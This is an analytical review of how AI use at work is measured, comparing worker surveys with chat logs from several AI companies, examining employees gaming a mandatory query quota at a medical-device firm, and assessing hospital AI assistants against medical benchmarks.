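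If every AI-assisted instance took the same number of chats, each task would have a chat share of 50 per cent. To calculate the adoption rates, a researcher would still need to know each task's share of all work and the share of all work that involves AI. Here AI assists 100 of the 1,000 instances, or 10 per cent, and Task A also makes up 10 per cent of the work. Task A's adoption rate is its chat share times the AI-assisted share of work, divided by Task A's share of work: 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 50 per cent.

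Estimating productivity gains also requires the overall rate of AI assistance. If AI made each assisted instance 20 per cent more productive, total output in this example would rise by 2 per cent. If AI assisted a tenth as many instances, the chat shares would be the same, but the gain would be only 0.2 per cent.

The number of chats per instance also depends on whether the company counts messages, as OpenAI does, or whole conversations, as Anthropic and Microsoft do.

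### How closely the sources match

To compare the survey with the logs, Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all cases in which a worker reported using AI for a task. They did this for O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities, then for two broader groupings of 37 and nine categories. Anthropic publishes shares for individual O\*NET tasks, so the researchers divided each task's share equally among the activities linked to it.

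The table shows how strongly the shares correlate, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The rank correlation uses only the order of the activities.

| Sources | 332 activities | 332 activities, by rank | 37 categories | 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
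| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The rank correlations are higher because a few very large shares dominate the ordinary correlations. The ten largest activities make up between 46 and 61 per cent of use in the logs, but 22 per cent in the survey. A single activity accounts for at least half of the squared differences between the survey and each log. The sources therefore agree better on which activities are common than on how common they are. Some of this agreement is probably easy to achieve, since activities such as driving vehicles should rank near the bottom in any source.

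Using broader categories improves agreement in some comparisons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results match closely across nine categories, which suggests that much of the disagreement between them comes from choosing among similar labels. A correlation based on nine points is fragile, though, and the survey still differs considerably from both.

Using broader categories does little to bring Microsoft's logs closer to what workers report. The logs come from Bing Copilot in 2024 and are a poor guide to how people use Microsoft's office assistant. Editing made up 22 per cent of what users wanted from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but only 1.6 per cent in the Bing data. Microsoft's researchers used similar methods for both, so much of this difference probably reflects who uses each product and what for.

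### Editing as a catch-all category

Bick and colleagues think a central problem is how classifiers assign chats to tasks. This table shows the largest activity in each source, with the percentage of workers whose occupation includes it and its percentage of AI use in all four:

| Activity | Workers whose occupation includes it | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
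| Edit written materials or documents | 2.4 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 11.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 6.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures | 43.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Far more than 2.4 per cent of workers edit text. But O\*NET lists editing as a separate activity for only a few occupations, and for others includes it in a larger activity, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. If a chat doesn't show that the user is a lawyer, the classifier assigns it to the activity whose title best fits the text, so "Edit written materials" includes chats from people in many jobs.

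If the labels followed O\*NET's logic, the 15.1 per cent figure would be implausible. By the formula for chat shares, if ChatGPT's users did the same mix of work as the people in the survey, an AI-assisted editing task would have to take at least 100 times as many messages as the average task to produce that share. Editing may well take more messages than most tasks, but surely not 100 times as many.

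The same problem arises with data analysis. Suppose an economics professor asks for help analysing data for a study. The O\*NET category that covers this work for economics professors is "Research topics in area of expertise", but a classifier would probably choose a category about analysing data, which O\*NET does not list for that occupation.

As further evidence, the researchers note that a few activities account for nearly all of the squared excess of the logs over the survey, while the shortfalls are spread across many activities. This fits their explanation but is weaker evidence than it seems, because large gaps are likely to be excesses whatever the cause. An activity's share in a log can exceed its share in the survey by 20 percentage points or more, but it cannot fall short by more than 4.1 points, because no activity has a larger share than that in the survey.

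Each log has a different catch-all task, and over-assignment to generic tasks does not explain that difference either. OpenAI counts messages instead of conversations, which may raise its share for editing, and programmers were a large part of Claude's early audience. The companies also gave their classifiers different instructions.

The survey also has vague categories. A manager who uses AI to plan a staff rota might reasonably tick "Direct organizational operations", but a classifier would hardly ever give a request that label. If the same manager asks AI to make a safety notice clearer, the log records editing and the survey may record directing operations. Both are correct, because the log describes the request and the survey describes the part of the job it served.

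Researchers could reduce the mismatch by using the same list of basic activities in surveys and logs. Some evidence suggests this would help. When earlier waves of the Real-Time Population Survey asked about basic activities, writing was the most common use of AI, as it was in OpenAI's data. Cai and colleagues have built one possible list by splitting O\*NET's tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", most of them a verb and an object, and grouping them under broader headings such as "Modify information". They have used it to classify AI software and robots, but not chats.

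### Differences in who uses each assistant

Even a perfect classifier would give different results for companies with different users. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations represented in several logs with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer plans and 52 per cent of its API traffic, but only 3.4 per cent of employment. Across detailed occupations, no log-based measure has a rank correlation above 0.41 with the share of workers who report using AI in the survey by Bick's team.

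This matters because economists use logs to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI, and then test whether employment has changed more in exposed occupations. Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis with ten such measures. Greater exposure was associated with lower employment after 2022 under all ten, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest.

They attribute the differences mainly to who uses each product. As evidence, they point out that Claude's consumer and API data give employment estimates with opposite signs, although Anthropic classifies both the same way. But API traffic also contains different kinds of requests, many of them generated by companies' software. The occupations in these logs are also inferred from the conversations. A teacher who asks for a short script may count as a programmer, so an occupation could look overrepresented partly because of classification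 errors.

### Weaknesses of the survey

Workers had to judge what counted as "regularly" using AI, and some may have forgotten occasional uses or not recognised AI built into other software. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for built-in AI, but people can also overstate their use. The survey also counts a worker once per task, however often they use AI for it, while a log counts every use, so the two sets of shares would differ even if everyone answered accurately.

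The survey showed workers only the ten most important activities in their occupation, which could make the survey and the logs look further apart than they are. The ten are likely to leave out routine work such as tidying up emails, which people often use AI for. The researchers checked that the activities they showed reflected work in general, and found a correlation of 0.88 with O\*NET and employment data, but this check does not cover whether the activities reflect the work people use AI for.

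Respondents belong to a commercial online panel and receive a small payment. The team weighted their answers to match official statistics and removed people who rushed or appeared to be bots. Weighting cannot correct for every difference, and people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others in the same job. However, ChatGPT use in this survey is close to estimates from other surveys, including one that recruited by post from a random sample of addresses.

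Some results for small groups look odd. About 61 per cent of construction equipment operators and 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers reported using AI at work, compared with 8 per cent of receptionists. The researchers suggest that workers with more autonomy find it easier to adopt AI. Careless answers could also be responsible, as could small samples, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. The same minimum applies to tasks, and ten of them have an adoption rate of zero. If 20 randomly chosen workers do a task and none uses AI for it, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

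Apart from OpenAI's, which come from a February 2026 release, the logs in the comparison are also older than most of the survey. The team used Anthropic data released in March 2025, although Anthropic published figures for November 2025 in January 2026. Newer data would probably not close the gap. Yin and Ogut found a rank correlation of 0.85 between occupations' exposure in Anthropic's first data and in its data from February 2026. Still, about 42 per cent of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking, so results for individual occupations could change.

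### Google's ATLAS

Bick and colleagues left out Google because it has not published figures for individual tasks. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.65 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. It samples roughly equal numbers from the Gemini app, Google's AI Mode search and the Gemini API, then weights them by how much people use each product. Work accounted for about 14 per cent of conversations in the app and AI Mode, and almost all API traffic.

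The sample leaves out Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and the content of paid API requests, so it probably underrepresents professional use.

Google's classifier first assigns each group of similar conversations to an occupation, then picks one of that occupation's tasks. This should make it less likely that chats from every job are assigned to one generic task. But the classifier still infers the occupation from the conversations, and a question about the tax implications of a contract could come from a lawyer, an accountant or someone in business operations.

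The researchers tested the classifier on about 16,000 invented work requests, each written for a known task. It identified the correct broad occupational group for 72 per cent of the clusters, the exact occupation for 42 per cent and the exact task for 23 per cent. Yet human reviewers found 86 per cent of its task labels on real clusters reasonable. Some invented requests may fit another task equally well, so the test may understate the classifier's accuracy. Even so, the gap shows that reviewers can find a label reasonable when it is wrong. Anthropic's check of its own task labels also relied on reviewers' approval, so it may have missed many such errors.

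Google found Gemini use by at least 50 people in 68 per cent of occupations, which together account for 88 per cent of US employment. The researchers also counted a task as covered if at least 25 people worldwide had used Gemini for it. Among occupations with at least one covered task, the median share of tasks covered was 21 per cent. About 30 per cent of all occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, compared with 36 per cent in the study of Claude by Handa and colleagues, but the two studies used different samples and minimum numbers of users.

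Google's figure of 21 per cent measures the share of an occupation's tasks for which at least some workers use Gemini. Axios' *Google* (2026) reports it as the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI, and Google's own report words it similarly. But if 25 accountants around the world used Gemini for every accounting task, the occupation would score 100 per cent even if no other accountant had ever tried it. Google calls AI use "shallow" because it covers few of an occupation's tasks, whereas Bick and colleagues use the word because, for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI.

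Work that needs analysis or judgement made up about 65 per cent of Gemini's work interactions. Users aimed to automate a whole task in fewer than 10 per cent of these conversations, compared with over a quarter of those about routine office work such as data entry. Axios notes that Anthropic reported more automation, but the definitions differ. If a user asks for a complete first draft and plans to rewrite it, Google counts this as partial drafting, while Anthropic might well count it as automation. So the figures can't show whether people delegate more to Claude than to Gemini.

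### Which findings from the logs hold up

The logs and the survey broadly agree. Both the survey and Google's logs show the most AI use in computing, business and other work with information, and much less in physical work. Writing ranks highly both in OpenAI's logs and in survey questions about basic activities. Shares of chats are still useful for describing what people ask of a particular assistant, which is what its developers need to know.

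If the company keeps the same classifier, changes over time within one log are a fairly reliable guide to how that assistant's traffic has changed. They are weaker evidence that individual workers have changed their habits.

Rankings of occupations are less reliable when researchers infer people's occupations from their chats. OpenAI's study of work across job boundaries partly avoids this problem because it used roles that people stated themselves.

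It is also risky to conclude that workers do not use AI for something because it is missing from a log. In Google's data, none of the tasks of stockers and order fillers reached 25 users, but about 15 per cent of people in that occupation said in the survey that they use generative AI at work. They may use another company's assistant, or ask Gemini for help with a message to a supervisor, which the classifier then assigns to a different occupation. Microsoft's estimates of work missing from Copilot have the same weakness.

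## What happens when an employer requires use

Logs can also overstate how much people use AI for their work. If an employer sets a quota, employees send some messages only to meet it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set a quota and later halved it. The five researchers, all at the University of Hong Kong, had the text of every message employees sent to the company's AI assistant.

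### The company and its quota

The company, which the researchers call MedTech Corp to protect its identity, makes medical devices in China and employs about 9,000 people. On 1 March 2025 it gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees access to an internal assistant, which ran on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and drew on the company's technical documents and customer records. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could get a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, rather than the 40 to 60 minutes it took to search by hand. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of employees had tried it.

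On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees to send at least 200 queries (single messages) a month. Anyone who fell short would get a warning the first time and, after repeated failures, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. Employees complained that the quota took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered it to 100. Headquarters had not looked at what the queries contained.

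### How the researchers judged the queries

The main sample runs from March to December 2025 and covers 42 branches. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee in the same month. They also used a language model to label each query as clearly work-related, generic, or personal and off-task. Off-task queries included a question about cooking fish in an air fryer and a request for a groom's wedding speech. They gave the model the employee's position and department but not the date or the quota in force, so the policy could not influence its labels.

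The model's labels agreed closely with the majority label of three people on 1,000 random queries (a kappa of 0.815). That kappa is about twice the figure for Microsoft's classifier of work activities, but Microsoft's classifier had the much harder task of choosing among 332 categories instead of three.

The labels describe a query's topic, not why the employee sent it. The model was instructed to treat a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so someone who typed only a product name to add to their count would pass. Employees could also avoid being flagged for repetition by rewording an old question. But some exact repeats may be honest attempts to get a better answer. The researchers doubt that many were, because repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline and became less common when the quota fell.

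### Signs of gaming

Under the 200-query quota, 31 per cent of queries were repeated or off-task. This figure alone does not prove gaming (raising the count without doing more useful work), because some employees would probably have asked personal questions without a quota. The number and timing of the queries are stronger evidence of gaming.

Among employees who used the assistant at all in a given month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. It is unlikely that so many people's work required exactly 200. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case study of the company, reports that employees risked a first warning only if they sent fewer than 180. Many therefore seem to have aimed for the announced 200 rather than the 180 that would have kept them safe from a warning.

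Employees also left many of their queries until late in the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for each of the last few workdays.

After the quota fell to 100 queries, the spike moved to 100 as well, with 11 per cent of active employees sending exactly that number. But 25 per cent now sent more than 110, so fewer people seem to have based their use on the quota. The share of repeated or off-task queries fell to 18 per cent.

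### Comparing branches

A simple before-and-after comparison might not separate the effects of the new quota from other changes. For example, employees might have lost interest in the assistant by July anyway. Gong and colleagues used differences in when branches adopted the cut, which arose because headquarters announced it in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule, while others waited for confirmation. Nineteen branches switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old quota all year.

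The researchers could therefore compare the change in use in branches that switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not. If average use fell from 90 to 58 queries in the first group and from 85 to 82 in the second, the estimated effect of the lower quota would be a fall of 29 queries (32 minus 3). This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for branches that start at different levels, but it assumes that use in both groups would have changed by the same amount if no branch had switched.

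The evidence reasonably supports that assumption. The two groups followed similar trends before the switch, and the characteristics the researchers checked did not predict when a branch would switch. Many employees in branches with the old quota kept sending about 200 queries, so news of the lower quota does not seem to have changed their behaviour much. Still, branches that switched had averaged 88 queries per employee a month beforehand, compared with 67 in those that never switched. That difference is not statistically significant, but with only 42 branches, the test could easily miss a real one. A branch that quickly relaxed an unpopular rule may also have been changing other things at the time.

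### What employees stopped sending

Lowering the quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 per cent of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90 per cent of the fall. The researchers also ran the analysis in several other ways, and the split between the two kinds of query varied:

| Analysis | Change in all queries | Change in repeated or off-task queries | Change in other work queries | Repeated or off-task share of the fall |
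|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 | 91% |
| Method that allows effects to differ between early and late switchers | −31.4 | −26.7 | −4.7 | 85% |
| Leaving out the month of the switch | −25.3 | −24.4 | −0.9 | 97% |
| Allowing each branch its own trend | −32.0 | −23.3 | −8.7 | 73% |

In every version, most of the fall came from repeated or off-task queries. The main estimate for other work queries is not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 14 queries a month to a rise of 7, so the data do not rule out a moderate loss of useful queries.

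The small average change also combines opposite changes in two groups. Employees who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota sent about 20 fewer work queries a month and 39 fewer repeated or off-task ones. Other employees sent about 14 more work queries and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones. The first group may have given up some useful queries, or the work queries they stopped sending may have been padding on a work topic, which the classifier cannot detect.

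Some of the remaining use did become more specific. The classifier also scored each query from 1 to 10 for its relevance to the employee's job, where a 10 meant a concrete task with details such as a product and a customer. When the quota fell, employees sent about 11.5 more of these top-scoring queries a month, not counting repeats. They had averaged between 12 and 15 before the cut.

### Sales after the cut

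Gong and colleagues had individual performance data only for sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. The staff's monthly sales rose by about 7 per cent when the quota fell, with a confidence interval from 1 to 14 per cent. The estimate changed little when the researchers left out any one branch.

The researchers suggest that sales staff may have spent less time filling the quota, used the assistant for more relevant tasks, or had fewer queries to catch up on at the end of the month. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

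The drop in wasted queries does not seem to explain much of a 7 per cent gain. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales. Sales staff sent 28 fewer of these queries after the cut, which would predict a rise of only 0.7 per cent. The true gain may be near the bottom of the confidence interval, or the cut may have helped in other ways, such as leaving the last days of the month free for closing deals. Something else may also have changed in the branches that switched.

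The result does not mean that using AI reduces sales. Sales staff tended to sell more in months when they sent more non-repeat, work-related queries. Gong and colleagues' January case study reported that a high total number of queries went with lower sales, but in the September paper that relationship is weak and not statistically significant.

### First-time users

After the quota was introduced, the share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8 per cent at the end of March to 46 per cent at the end of April and 59.1 per cent at the end of June. Every branch introduced the quota at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have started anyway. But such a sharp rise immediately after the order suggests that the quota caused much of it.

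After three months under a rule that required employees to use the tool or face fines, about 41 per cent had not sent a single query. A requirement to use a tool is therefore not a reliable sign that everyone used it. The researchers do not report how many people the company fined.

First use could also mean just a single query. No branch dropped the quota completely during the study, so we don't know how many new users would have continued by choice. Data from one company also can't show which quota works best or how much gaming to expect elsewhere. Employees with a more useful assistant or a much lower quota might have had little reason to pad their counts.

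### Other companies that track use

Some employers require a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). It is not clear how many do. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* puts the share of US workers whose employers require them to use AI at 6 per cent, but 89 per cent of its respondents had used AI for work, so they may not be typical.

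Employees may also game a measure that carries no fine. Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and internal leaderboards tracked how many tokens people used. Some staff had AI agents carry out unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the Financial Times. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped one leaderboard in May 2026.

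In October an Amazon memo to engineers called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity, but said that usage metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It encouraged managers to look at the heaviest and lightest users on their teams, and asked them to check whether the heaviest users were producing more. That check is sensible, but the correlation may weaken if engineers think a low count will make them look bad.

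### Reading an employer's log

The MedTech results give reason to doubt rankings of employers by volume alone. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* uses output tokens per active user as "a proxy for depth of use" when it compares the heaviest-using firms with typical ones. MedTech's branches would have looked like deeper users under the higher quota by a similar measure, queries per employee, even though nearly a third of their queries under that quota were repeated or off-task.

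A quota can also change the mix of work that appears in usage logs. Gong and colleagues sorted queries into asking, doing and expressing, the categories from OpenAI's consumer study. Lowering the quota reduced asking by 31 queries a month and raised doing by about three, probably because short questions are the quickest way to fill a quota. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that employees had moved from seeking information to producing work with AI, when the company had changed its quota. Microsoft's researchers saw a similar shift away from information questions on Copilot in 2025. Changes in employers' policies are another possible explanation for that shift, though there is no evidence that quotas caused it.

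In the ChatGPT Enterprise study, Chatterji and colleagues had data on when each organisation adopted the product and how much it was used, but neither would show whether an employer had set a usage quota. For their industry comparison, Counts and colleagues chose companies with "significant" and sustained Copilot use, which could over-represent employers that push staff to use it.

Anyone publishing an employer's usage log should state whether use was optional. If it was required, readers also need to know what the employer counted, how much use it required, when the rule applied and what happened to people who fell short.

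Without that information, researchers can look for spikes at round numbers, surges before a deadline and exact repeats. These checks work best within a single company, because spikes at different quotas would blur together in a pooled sample. They would also miss some gaming of leaderboards, which have no threshold for people to stop at. *Adoption Telemetry* proposes measures that are harder to fake, such as several weeks of continuous use with successful tasks, but warns that these too would become less reliable if employers made them targets.

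## Hospital staff and physicians

Hospitals have also begun to publish what their staff ask AI assistants, in studies that report no quota like MedTech's. Black, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, analysed a chat tool at Stanford's children's hospital in California. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant that Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its patient records. The two deployments differ in almost everything that could affect the results:

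| | Stanford | Saint-Luc |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B, on the hospital's own server |
| Period | April 2024 to February 2025 | One-month pilot, then 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
| Users | Staff in 239 roles, very few of them physicians | 28 physicians, then 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 30,503 | 482, then 14,910 |
| Link to patient records | None described | Yes |
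| Text that the classifier read | All of the user's prompts | The first prompt and the conversation's title |

### A general chat tool at Stanford

The Stanford tool was a secure version of GPT-4o that complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Few physicians used it, because most work for the affiliated university, which encourages them to use a different chatbot. Non-clinicians made up 98 per cent of users with a known role, but this group includes nurses, because Black and colleagues define a clinician as someone who diagnoses, treats and prescribes.

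Writing emails and documents accounted for 53.9 per cent of use. Other work on text that users supplied, such as summarising an article, made up 9.1 per cent, brainstorming 6.7 per cent and general questions 6.1 per cent. Only 3.5 per cent involved messages to patients and families, such as a script for schedulers to tell families about waiting times.

GPT-4o also did the classification. Three physicians labelled samples by hand, and the team revised the instructions where the model made errors. The classifier's input did not include the tool's answers, so the results can't be used to judge their quality. The study also reports no user ratings. The closest thing to a measure of reuse is the share of users with more than five interactions, which rose from 20.7 per cent in September 2024 to 43.7 per cent by the end of the study. Part of that rise is automatic, because a person's running total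 can only go up.

### Use outside the tool's purpose

Black and colleagues put 5.9 per cent of conversations in a category called "answer medical knowledge questions". They describe these conversations as involving clinical decision-making, which they regard as outside the tool's purpose, but the category is much broader. One user listed a patient's epilepsy drugs and symptoms and asked for a differential diagnosis, meaning the conditions that could explain the symptoms. That question bears on a clinical decision. Another user asked about the symptoms of RSV, a common respiratory virus, and could have been a nurse preparing a leaflet or the parent of a sick child.

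The category probably misses some clinical judgement too. Staff asked for letters to persuade insurers that a patient needed a particular test or drug, and a classifier could easily count those as document writing. The researchers suggest the clinical questions came from the few clinicians on the system or from staff who deal with insurers, but inconsistent job titles limited how well they could check this.

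Some use had nothing to do with the hospital. Staff asked for a joke, a tagline for a baby shower game and the price of Tesla shares. The classifier had no category for personal use, so we don't know how common it was.

The researchers recommend training for each role and dashboards that alert managers to patterns such as a spike in clinical questions from a non-clinical department. With the current categories, these alerts would flag the question about RSV as readily as the one about epilepsy drugs, and they might miss the letters to insurers.

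### An assistant inside patient records

Saint-Luc's assistant opens inside Epic, the software that holds the hospital's records, and use is optional. When someone asks a question, the system works in four steps:

1. Epic identifies the user and the patient, and releases only data that this user may already see.
2. The software adds the patient's age, sex, allergies, conditions and medication to the prompt, along with up to 20 of the hospital's own notes and reports, to a limit of 50,000 characters.
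3. Depending on the user's settings, it can add up to ten recent documents from other healthcare providers, and search medical literature and the hospital's procedures.
4. The model writes an answer, and the interface lists the documents it used, with links.

During most of the pilot, only the hospital's own clinical documents were available. The mix of requests changed after the pilot, when the hospital opened the assistant to nurses and students as well as physicians:

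| Purpose of the conversation | Pilot | Hospital-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Diagnosis (pilot) or clinical decision support (hospital-wide) | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Griot and colleagues conclude that clinicians mainly use the assistant to find and combine information, not to outsource diagnosis. The figures support this, but they probably understate diagnostic use. If a doctor first asks for a summary and then asks what could explain a drop in oxygen levels, the classifier processes only the request for a summary. Looking up an old scan is also often part of diagnosis.

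Both the category and the users changed, so the drop from 25.1 to 11.0 per cent doesn't show that physicians lost interest in diagnostic help. The 11.0 per cent is still 1,643 conversations in 159 days, or about ten a day.

Just over half of the users (561 of 1,028) returned at least once a week after first trying the assistant. This measure favours newcomers, because someone who started in the final week needed only one conversation to qualify. The paper also reports a median of one conversation per user per day, presumably counting only days when they used the assistant. If those 561 people had each started one conversation a day throughout the period, the total would have been about 89,000.

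Nobody checked the answers systematically. Pilot users rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 of them positively. Across the hospital, users rated fewer than 1 per cent of answers, giving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings. The most common reason pilot users gave for a negative rating was that the assistant had left something out. In one case, it couldn't find pathology results because the software had not indexed them correctly.

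The ratings are also hard to interpret. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer while complaining that it had got the details of an eye operation wrong. The only hallucination users reported was a statement that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The statement was true, but nobody had yet written it in the record.

### How access to records changes the questions

One Saint-Luc physician asked, "Can you find an explanation for the desaturation?" An assistant can answer this only if it has that patient's record. When it does, users can leave out facts that the software supplies and ask for things that only the record contains, such as a past dose or a test result from another hospital. Without access, they have to type or paste in the facts, as the Stanford user did with the epilepsy drugs. Finding and summarising information made up 63 per cent of conversations at Saint-Luc,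 while most requests at Stanford were for text that needed no patient record.

Part of this difference must come from the users' jobs. At Boston Children's Hospital, 55.8 per cent of operations staff who signed up for an in-house chatbot wanted it mainly for administrative work, compared with 21.1 per cent of clinicians, according to *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*. But jobs don't seem to explain all of the difference. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians tried ChatGPT without full access to records and did not report looking up patient facts as a main use.

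Record access also makes answers easier to check. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a similar assistant at Duke University that links every claim to its source in the record. But when doctors ask short questions, the assistant has to infer what they left out. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models on such implicit questions in simulated cases and found even the strongest far from reliable.

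### What Mayo clinicians worried about

The evidence from Mayo comes from surveys, not usage logs. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise in early 2026, using GPT-5.2 models. Twenty physicians and other prescribing clinicians answered a survey near the start, and 17 answered one at the end.

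In the initial survey, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using ChatGPT for clinical reasoning. In the final survey, 5 of 17 did, while 8 mentioned documentation and summaries and 7 mentioned research or other projects. Souaid and colleagues suggest that clinicians tried many things at first and then settled on lower-risk tasks where the tool was useful. This is plausible, but with so few respondents the change could easily be due to chance. Seven people also joined between the surveys, and because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not track how individuals' use changed.

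Respondents worried most about false or poorly sourced answers (10 of 20 at the start and 7 of 17 at the end). The number worried about privacy rose from 4 to 7, even though the hospital had told participants that the accounts complied with HIPAA. A few mentioned harm to patients, legal liability, over-reliance or loss of skill. Even so, most respondents in both surveys said the tool saved time or made them more efficient.

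Several respondents preferred tools that link to medical evidence, such as OpenEvidence, for higher-stakes questions. ChatGPT logs alone would therefore leave out some of the most important questions these clinicians ask AI.

### What medical benchmarks test

Saint-Luc tests each new version of its model before updating, using its own tasks and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Exam questions are easy to score, but they no longer distinguish between the best models. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026), a November review of medical benchmarks, tested eight models on three sets of medical knowledge questions, including one based on board exams for doctors. The top three models scored at least 85 out of 100 on every set.

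OpenAI's HealthBench instead uses 5,000 realistic conversations developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A grader checks each answer against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o, the model behind Stanford's tool, scored 32.0 per cent, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2 per cent, according to an OpenAI chart. By November 2026, HealthBench too had stopped distinguishing well between models, and the InclusionMed team left it out of its index.

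HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, is closer to clinicians' own use. Its 525 cases come from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and AI (*MDIA*, 2026). OpenAI reported at the benchmark's launch that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Among the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations.

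These scores measure how well an answer meets the criteria, not patient outcomes. Some of the criteria are also wrong or disputed. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared 985 clinical criteria from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 89 per cent of them and contradicted 28 of the criteria.

Other benchmarks require work in patient records. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turned real consultations into 100 tasks in which a model must find data, make a decision, place orders and write up the case. The best model completed 46 per cent of the tasks in May, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62 per cent in the November review. A single failed step fails the whole task, so Fable 5.1 failed 38 per cent of the tasks even though it failed only about 9 per cent of the individual steps.

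Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can answer questions about long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9 per cent.

### Which hospital tasks the benchmarks cover

The table matches each main logged task with the closest medical benchmark. The results for PhysicianBench and HealthBench Professional are medians for the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*.

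| Logged task | Share of use | Closest benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails and documents | 53.9% (Stanford) | No close match | None |
| Finding information in a record | 36.8% (Saint-Luc) | Retrieval steps in PhysicianBench | 4.9% of steps failed |
| Summarising a record | 26.5% (Saint-Luc) | MLCR-AA | Best model passed 43.9% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% (Saint-Luc) | Documentation steps in PhysicianBench | 14.6% of steps failed |
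| Clinical decision support | 11.0% (Saint-Luc) | Clinical decisions in HealthBench Professional | 55.5 out of 100 |
| Medical questions | 5.9% (Stanford) | Medical knowledge questions | Top three models scored at least 85 |

The biggest gap is in ordinary office work. Black and colleagues tried to match their categories of use to MedHELM, a benchmark suite built around 121 medical tasks. Five categories had no counterpart: emails and documents, work on supplied texts, brainstorming, technical support and coding. Together they made up about 77 per cent of use at Stanford. General benchmarks test some office work, but a model that writes good business memos may still use the wrong tone in a letter to a worried family.

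Diagnosis and treatment also make up a far larger share of benchmark tasks than of logged conversations. About 70 per cent of the 1,034 tasks in *InclusionMed*'s index concern one or the other, while only 11.0 per cent of conversations at Saint-Luc asked for clinical decision support. These figures exaggerate the difference a little, because many of the benchmark tasks also involve finding information in records.

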